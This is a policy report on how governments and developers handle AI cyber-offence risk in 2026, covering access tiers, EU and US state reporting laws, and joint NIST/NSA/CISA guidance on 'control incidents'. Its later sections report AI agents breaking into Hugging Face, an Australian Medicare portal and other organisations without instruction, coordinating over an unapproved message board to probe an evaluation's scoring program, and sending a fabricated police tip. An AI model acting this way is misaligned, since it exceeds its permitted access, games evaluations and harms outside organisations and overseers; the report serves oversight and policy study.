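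Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair, grounded in technical facts and set out in statute, but that this order met none of those conditions. Just Security suggests that without broader AI safety rules, the department may have no option except one-off private letters. Mayer Brown proposes a modest improvement, in which the department would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer.

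### Access tiers

Developers began restricting their strongest models before the government intervened. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release when it announced the model in April 2026. It gave access to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. By June, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had moved to two tiers. The public got the general skills of the strongest model, but a filter blocked answers to cyber requests it detected as risky and passed those requests to a weaker model.

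OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement after its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it can devise new attacks on well-protected targets from only a broad goal and carry them out from start to finish. Zero Energy came close to testing this ability. A model also reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human intervention.

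On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach it (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. The published examples mostly concern browsers and one operating system, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's claim that the skill extends to "many" critical systems.

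OpenAI can release a model at the Critical level, but it must have stronger safeguards in place both during development and before the public gets the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to build these safeguards, then planned a general version that refuses advanced cyber work. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

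In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that came with a jailbreak, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself still complied with about one in twelve, so OpenAI adds separate filters and account monitoring, and accepts that these will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

These tiers are based on what users do and how far the developer trusts them, which seems a better guide to danger than nationality. Read literally, the June order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost it. But the government has some reason to want a say in who gets access, because a developer choosing its own partners may favour large customers, and it knows less than an intelligence agency about which organisations foreign spies have infiltrated.

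Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the June request to restrict GPT-5.6 as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Both claims could be accurate in a narrow sense. After Fable 5 went offline, a company would probably not add a partner the White House had advised against, even if it didn't formally need approval.

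### Allies ask for access

British hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline, according to the MP Al Carns. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked the United States to exempt British people and companies. An American official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" because the government was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere, according to a copy of the article on Awesome Capital (2026). Refusing exemptions is consistent with that aim if the fault lay in the safeguards, because they would be equally faulty in every country. But the same reasoning would apply to the United States, and the order didn't cover American users.

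Politicians in Europe mostly concluded that their countries depended too much on American companies. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed his country for putting safety rules ahead of building competitive AI. The British government answered in the House of Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in the country's AI capabilities, including £1.1 billion for hardware.

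The order also undercut another American policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) explains that in July 2025 Trump had created a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and tools. Buyers now had to consider that the US government might cut off part of the package with little warning. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* compares this to American surveillance, which Europeans still distrusted even after the Obama administration added safeguards, and the EU's highest court twice struck down data-transfer agreements.

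### The bar on foreign testers

The restrictions then affected the government bodies that test models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. AISI's Henry de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

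Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior American official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Only weeks earlier, however, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American authorities may have finished testing Astra first, but if not, the policy was newer than the official suggested.

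A government could reasonably want to see a dangerous model before anyone abroad does, because each extra copy or account is another thing for spies to steal. But shutting out AISI also removes a check on the models that Americans use, because AISI looks for weaknesses in the safeguards and reports them to the developer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more models to be withheld, because the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought a British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious".

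AISI's exclusion was brief. The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites the Telegraph. British officials had pressed for access at a gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York, according to The Tribune's report on Narayan's 12 October speech, *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, when asked whether the access would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

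The EU got later and more limited access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and about three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use, according to Bloomberg.

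## Cyber offence as a risk that developers must assess and report by law

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic bound one company for 18 days. Legislators in Europe and several American states have instead imposed lasting duties on every developer of very large models. They treat cyber offence as one of several severe risks, alongside biological weapons and loss of control, and require developers to assess their own models for it, reduce it and report on it. These duties apply even when the person who misuses the model is overseas and has no connection to the developer.

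The case for placing this duty on developers depends on their ability to act. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the police may never identify him, and the hospital can't alter the model. The developer can test the model before release, add safeguards and withdraw it if necessary. The developer also earns money from the model, while much of the harm from an intrusion falls on people who were never its customers. A developer that spends months on safeguards may lose business to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to do the work.

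### The American attempt of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a *dual-use foundation model* as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evading human control by deception, and "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against the dangerous use.

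The order told the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of *red-team* tests, in which specialists probe a system for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST wrote guidance on these tests, developers had to include the results of any they had run on the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits. A developer that hadn't run any such tests had no results to report. The order also gave the government no power to stop a release because of a bad result.

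In January 2024 Commerce sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned in the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer questions from the department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that the answers would cover tests of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to assist in cyberattacks.

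The rule rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. Officials therefore justified it largely by arguing that arms makers would need to know which models were reliable and secure enough to build into their products. They estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

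*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's AI policy tracker, listed the rule as not finalised in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. A second order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review all government actions taken under the revoked order.

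### Computing power or capability

Order 14110 used two criteria that select different models. It defined a dual-use model mostly by its capabilities, but set the reporting threshold by computing power, at least until Commerce chose a better test.

Engineers often estimate the operations needed to train a model as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the American threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 2.4 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the threshold.

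A company could train a conversational model with well over 10²⁶ operations but remove most computer code from the data, leaving the model poor at hacking. Another company could take a modest open-weight model and train it further on thousands of hacking exercises. The second model would stay far below 10²⁶ operations but may be much more useful to a criminal. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover only the first model, while a capability threshold, such as the one the NSA sets under Executive Order 14409, should cover only the second.

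Legislators have mostly chosen thresholds based on training compute, because a developer knows the figure before training begins and an official can check it without testing the model. Testers can measure capability only once the model exists, and their results depend on how hard they try. Duties based on a compute threshold can therefore begin early enough for a developer to change its plans.

The threshold also goes out of date. In 2024 Commerce noted that all or virtually all models then in use were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. More models pass a fixed threshold as companies buy more computing power, but better training methods let smaller models acquire the same skills, such as the cheap open-weight models that researchers used to reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries.

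In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) objected more mildly in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. They wanted lawmakers to consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" as well as its size, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. California still used a compute threshold. The law's drafters conceded that the number was an imperfect starting point, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025).

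### The European route

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public safety or fundamental rights, and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The 200-billion-parameter model above would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its test results or number of users.

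Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this in more detail than the Act does. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show that it meets its legal duties another way.

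Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: "cyber offence"; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence is the risk that a model will enable people who previously lacked the skill to carry out large, sophisticated attacks, or help skilled attackers do more damage.

Under the Code, a developer that wants to release a model that is good at finding bugs must first describe how the model could lead to harm, for example if a ransomware gang used it against hospitals. The developer then tests the model, trying at least as hard as such a gang would to get good results from it, and in most cases also brings in independent evaluators. It compares the results with the capability tiers it set in advance in its safety framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold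 it. It reports all of this to the EU AI Office, normally before release, and keeps monitoring for problems afterwards.

The developer sets the tiers and is the first to judge what is acceptable. OpenAI similarly uses its own "High" and "Critical" levels, but here a European regulator receives the developer's reasoning and can challenge it.

The Code also covers the theft of model weights, since a thief who copies them escapes the developer's safeguards, much like the user of an open-weight model. Signatories must decide whom their security is meant to keep out, including at least criminals outside the company and disloyal employees, and protect the weights accordingly. These requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption is sensible, since stealing such a model would gain the thief little, but it will cover more models as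 open-weight ones improve.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can require a developer to provide information, such as how it secures its weights, and can run its own evaluation of a model. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is much more legal power than AISI or the NSA has over a release. But the EU's own cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 about three months late, which suggests that legal authority over the European market doesn't guarantee early access to a model made in California.

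### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers more clearly liable for harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and a year later signed a lighter law, SB 53, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise that requires transparency rather than giving the state control.

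SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework every year that describes how the company is governed, how it follows recognised standards, and how it identifies and reduces major risks, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security. The public is therefore unlikely to see a detailed account of a model's hacking skill.

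The law concerns *catastrophic risk*, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid may therefore qualify if a criminal leaves an AI agent to carry it out unsupervised, but probably not if he gets an exploit from the model and runs the attack himself, however much damage he does. The EU Code covers both cases because its criterion is how much a model helps an attacker.

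The reporting rules are narrower still, because most reportable incidents have to involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Few real intrusions would qualify, even though the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks as an example of incidents that companies must report. From what has been reported, the South Korean data breaches that the FBI described fell far short of these thresholds.

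CalMatters notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to California's law. The New York bill originally went further. In September 2025, ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* described it as requiring reports of a potential risk of serious harm even before an incident. Lawmakers then amended it to follow the Californian model more closely. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers much less time to report than California's law does.

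| Rule | What happened | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
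| California, SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent threat to life or of serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The Californian deadlines also appear in a bill analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The European deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved. That could take weeks if the attacker used the model through a stolen account, so officials might not hear of an attack until weeks afterwards, even with a two-day deadline. A 15-day deadline is also long compared with the hours that the fastest ARTEX attackers needed.

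Congress could override some of these laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create federal rules and temporarily displace certain state laws on AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### Newsom's proposal to intervene

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of developers' tests and attacked other companies, Newsom asked for advice on several of the ideas he had vetoed two years earlier. The state's Government Operations Agency and a panel of outside experts produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented on 18 November.

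The report proposes that the state set minimum standards and license independent organisations to test models against those standards throughout development. This could build on two laws that California had already passed. SB 813 creates a framework for such organisations and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank, notes that the proposal would also place independent safety monitors inside the companies.

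Auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they examine hires them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel therefore suggests that officials could choose the auditor for each evaluation.

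The most far-reaching recommendation is a power to order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

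Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* includes major cyberattacks among the dangers that could justify intervention if the developer can't or won't act itself. If an agent were spreading through hospital networks, for example, the developer would have to follow a plan prepared with its cloud providers, which might mean disabling the agent, cutting off access or halting a training run. Independent testers would have checked beforehand that the plan worked and that the model could not resist it or copy itself elsewhere. According to the report, this would be difficult for models already running on other people's servers. Such a plan would do little about an open-weight model on a criminal's own machine.

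The proposal would also shorten the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, with 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. It would let the state limit the use of AI in designing new AI.

None of this was law by early December. Newsom, whose term ends in January, wanted legislators to act within 30 days because waiting for the next administration would mean a delay of "five, six months", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). On 1 December he said he would issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for laws that had not yet passed. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". The decision whether to call a special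 session of the legislature would probably be Becerra's.

### Can paperwork stop an intrusion?

Publishing a framework doesn't fix vulnerabilities, and a report sent 15 days after an attack comes too late to help the victim. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made a related objection to SB 53, arguing that developers would have to spend time and money preparing for "hypothetical risks" instead of addressing demonstrable harm. For cyber offence, that money might pay for better filters or for engineers to fix flaws.

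Supporters reply that the document matters because a developer has to assess a model's hacking skill before it can honestly describe that assessment, and then has to do what the document says. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks, in the words of an Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis, so the state's attorney general can pursue a developer that breaks a promise about safeguards. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which gives officials a way to learn of a false account. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it makes disclosure compulsory for competitors as well.

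The first year gives each side some evidence. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so publishing a framework was not enough to prevent a serious failure. But SB 53 had not required an independent audit of OpenAI's containment, and it probably did not require developers to report an intrusion that injured nobody. The episode shows that California's law required too little. It is weaker evidence of how the stricter European duties would perform, since the Commission could not enforce them until August.

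SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. Delaying a profitable model by a day could easily cost that developer more. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million.

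## AI agents that break in unprompted, and the reporting of incidents

Laws against misuse mostly assume that somebody wants to break in. In the summer of 2026, however, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers while working on a task or a test, with no instruction to do so and no criminal or hostile state behind them. Officials therefore began to describe a danger in which the software itself is the intruder and the organisation running it is best placed to stop it.

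### The intrusions of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity challenges broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. ITPro reports that they reached its production database. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Kristen Moore of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, pointed out that nobody had told the models to attack an outside organisation (Scimex, 2026).

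METR investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If that's right, other developers could see similar behaviour, since they too train and test agents against a score.

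On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga says Anthropic mainly blamed failures in its test software and operations. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. In one case, a security vendor's system and 14 others installed a malicious software package that came from a test.

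Google and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model committed in May. The Mitiga executive counts about 30 disclosed cases from the four companies between July and October, and estimates the real number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. These totals are rough because they depend on what the companies looked for and published, and on how one counts. CNA reports that the disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the problem.

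The case with the largest political effect happened in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. It collected public files and private ones containing general Medicare data. Accounts differ on how many systems it reached. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* mentions three government websites, while The Guardian's reporting, as relayed by UA.News, lists Services Australia, which operates the portal, and three other systems.

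OpenAI learned of the breach in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, through a low-level public email inbox. About a week earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

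### Why look at whoever runs the agent?

Police and intelligence services normally try to identify attackers, deter them or take away their tools. None of this works on an agent that breaks in while gathering health statistics. Services Australia could not have known that the agent existed, but OpenAI could see its instructions and actions and could have switched it off. The company running an agent also decides what to connect it to, which gives the company a chance to prevent an intrusion before a victim could detect one.

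The concern extends beyond AI laboratories. In August the NCSC warned that agents can carry out unintended or unsanctioned activity and that the risk grows with their autonomy, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Miller's *Cyber security* reports that when the British company HelmGuard started monitoring its own agents, it found they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. Such actions typically came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a busy employee would be unlikely to look. HelmGuard has a commercial interest in these findings, but its examples are mundane enough to be believable.

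The older advice still applies under this framing, because an agent needs a weakness to get in. One expert in the Scimex collection insisted that institutions must not use "the AI went rogue" to shift responsibility. In Anthropic's case, people had connected the machines to the internet, and the same behaviour would have been harmless in a correctly isolated test.

### What counts as a control incident

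On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published joint guidance consisting of ten voluntary practices. The technical ones are ways to limit what an agent can reach, monitor what it does and stop it quickly. The guidance's definitions are newer than its technical advice and will probably remain in use longer.

The guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed it to take and, in doing so, compromises limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. These limits can be implicit, so a developer need not have explicitly forbidden the agent to break into Medicare. The action can happen in training, testing or everyday use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside. A *near-miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. HelmGuard's blocked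 attempt to fetch secrets would plausibly be a near-miss.

American law already defines a *cybersecurity incident*. Roughly, it is an event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks the law or security policies, or imminently threatens to. The two definitions overlap without matching:

| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
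|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs a model to break into a hospital | No, because the criminal instructed it | Yes |
| An agent under test breaks into another company unprompted | Yes | Yes |
| An agent obeys instructions that an outsider planted in a web page, and sends the outsider its owner's files | Not on that ground, because an adversary instructed it | Yes |
| An agent under test sends the police a false tip that nobody asked for | Yes, if significant | Doubtful, because no computer system need be at risk |

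The last case is based on a real incident. According to TechRadar, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that this went undetected for 72 days. An ordinary security team looking for stolen passwords and strange logins could easily miss such an incident. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside cybersecurity include unauthorised contact with outsiders, financial transactions and the movement of physical machinery.

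The hijacked agent is harder to classify than it looks in the table, because it may go beyond its planted instructions. Suppose an outsider uses hidden text to instruct an agent to copy one file, and the agent then breaks into a neighbouring system to get a better copy. Neither the agent's owner nor the outsider asked for the break-in, so it seems to be a control incident within a cyberattack.

Anthropic's misconfigured tests are even harder to classify. Testers who tell a model to attack whatever it can reach, wrongly believing it is in a sealed simulation, have arguably directed it to attack the real companies it then finds. But they never meant those companies to be part of the task, and the agencies' examples include the exploitation of a misconfiguration introduced by human error. The classification determines whether the voluntary reports cover the event at all. The developer also has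 to decide what is "significant", since the agencies have left severity scores for future work.

The victim's logs may not show which kind of incident it was. How the incident is classified, and who gets much of the blame, may therefore depend on records of the agent's instructions, which are held by the company with the most to lose.

NIST is considering a similar division in its main guidance on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

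### Telling the victims, the government and the public

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. The National Law Review describes them in some detail:

- **Affected parties.** The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to something else. It should give their security teams timelines and transcripts of what the agent did.
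- **Government.** The developer should first meet any legal duty to report, for example to CISA. It should then voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA's about control incidents and near-misses. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, since an ordinary breach report covers little more than the damaged system.
- **The public.** The developer should publish details where appropriate, and "as early as feasible", in the words The Vanguard USA quotes.

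Under these practices, OpenAI should have sent Services Australia a timeline and transcripts that its security staff could use, rather than emailing a public inbox. But the voluntary reports to government would have gone to two American agencies, one of them an intelligence agency. The US government might therefore learn how an agent got into an ally's systems before the ally does.

The Mitiga executive complains that the guidance does little for victims. None of the listed victims was training or testing an agent when it was hit, so none belongs to the guidance's main audience. The complaint is a little unfair, because notifying victims is one of the ten practices, but they do need advice of their own. A company that deletes its access logs after 30 days can't reconstruct a breach it hears about 84 days later. The executive recommends keeping logs longer and storing them where an agent can't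 alter them, since the victim's own records are independent evidence of what the agent did.

The guidance has no penalties, though courts and insurers could give it some force. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that ignored the practices and then suffered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would have to explain why it had ignored them.

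### Britain, Australia and the United States

Governments that want to make incident reporting compulsory have to decide who must report. Most existing rules on cyber incidents put the duty on the victim, which knows what happened to its own systems but may never learn that an AI agent did it. The agent's developer can explain how the agent behaved but may not know that anything happened.

| Measure | Who would report | Status |
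|---|---|---|
| US guidance on control incidents | Developers, voluntarily | Published 16 October 2026 |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure | Final rule pending in September 2026 |
| US Senate bill | Large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, within 72 hours | Under consideration |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services and their IT providers, within 24 hours for serious attacks | Still before Parliament in late November 2026 |
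| Australian AI legislation | AI companies, deadline undecided | Planned for 2027 |

Britain's bill was originally about the networks of essential services. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that the government had broadened the test for which incidents these services and their providers must report. *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that technology providers would also have to tell their customers about significant incidents.

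After the agent intrusions, the bill gained a second purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agents and said Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks. In a speech that day, he promised changes to the bill, including the reporting of serious incidents and near-misses, to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that any reporting duty might fall only on the "victims", the operators of essential services, and not on AI companies, ITPro reports.

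A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would partly answer Polo, since British officials could question a laboratory in California, but only once they knew there was something to ask about.

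The Commons debated the Lords' changes on 24 November. According to Miller, the clause applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and the minister could not immediately give an example of such an incident. The Medicare breach would have been an obvious one. Miller also notes that reporting near-misses would remain voluntary. That seems a weakness, because a blocked intrusion reveals the same faulty behaviour as a successful one, before anyone gets hurt. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further and proposed an international agreement under which developers would be open about the risks and "quick to report incidents", according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

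Australia plans to regulate AI developers directly. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. A new AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Developers would also have to keep safety controls in place throughout development and use, manage serious risks and publish their safety frameworks. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

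OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Reuters reports that they acknowledged they could currently choose whether to notify anyone. A reporting duty burdens a developer much less than a limit on what it can build, which may help explain why the companies would welcome one.

A deadline that runs from discovery, like the European ones, would have removed only part of the 84-day delay, because OpenAI did not discover the Medicare breach until August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened. If OpenAI had then taken the full 72 hours of a 72-hour deadline, Australia would still have waited at least 47 days. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, therefore told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting has to come with proper monitoring of what agents do as they run.

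The American administration has put more emphasis on encouraging organisations to report incidents. When the president's AI task force met on 12 November, Emil Michael of the Pentagon described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA. The members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. A bank that admits to a breach may be sued by its customers, so its lawyers have reason to keep the details quiet.

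The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that monitor their systems for threats from claims that they broke wiretapping or surveillance rules. Businesses also rely on it when they exchange information about threats with each other and the government. The act doesn't require AI developers to disclose anything about their agents, and it expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

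American companies can also have several overlapping duties to report the same attack. SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues that one complete report to CISA should be enough, and that CISA should pass it to other agencies with its legal protections intact. CISA could then spot a campaign that no single victim can see. This could be particularly useful with AI agents, because one faulty test may affect a dozen organisations that have no reason to share what they saw.

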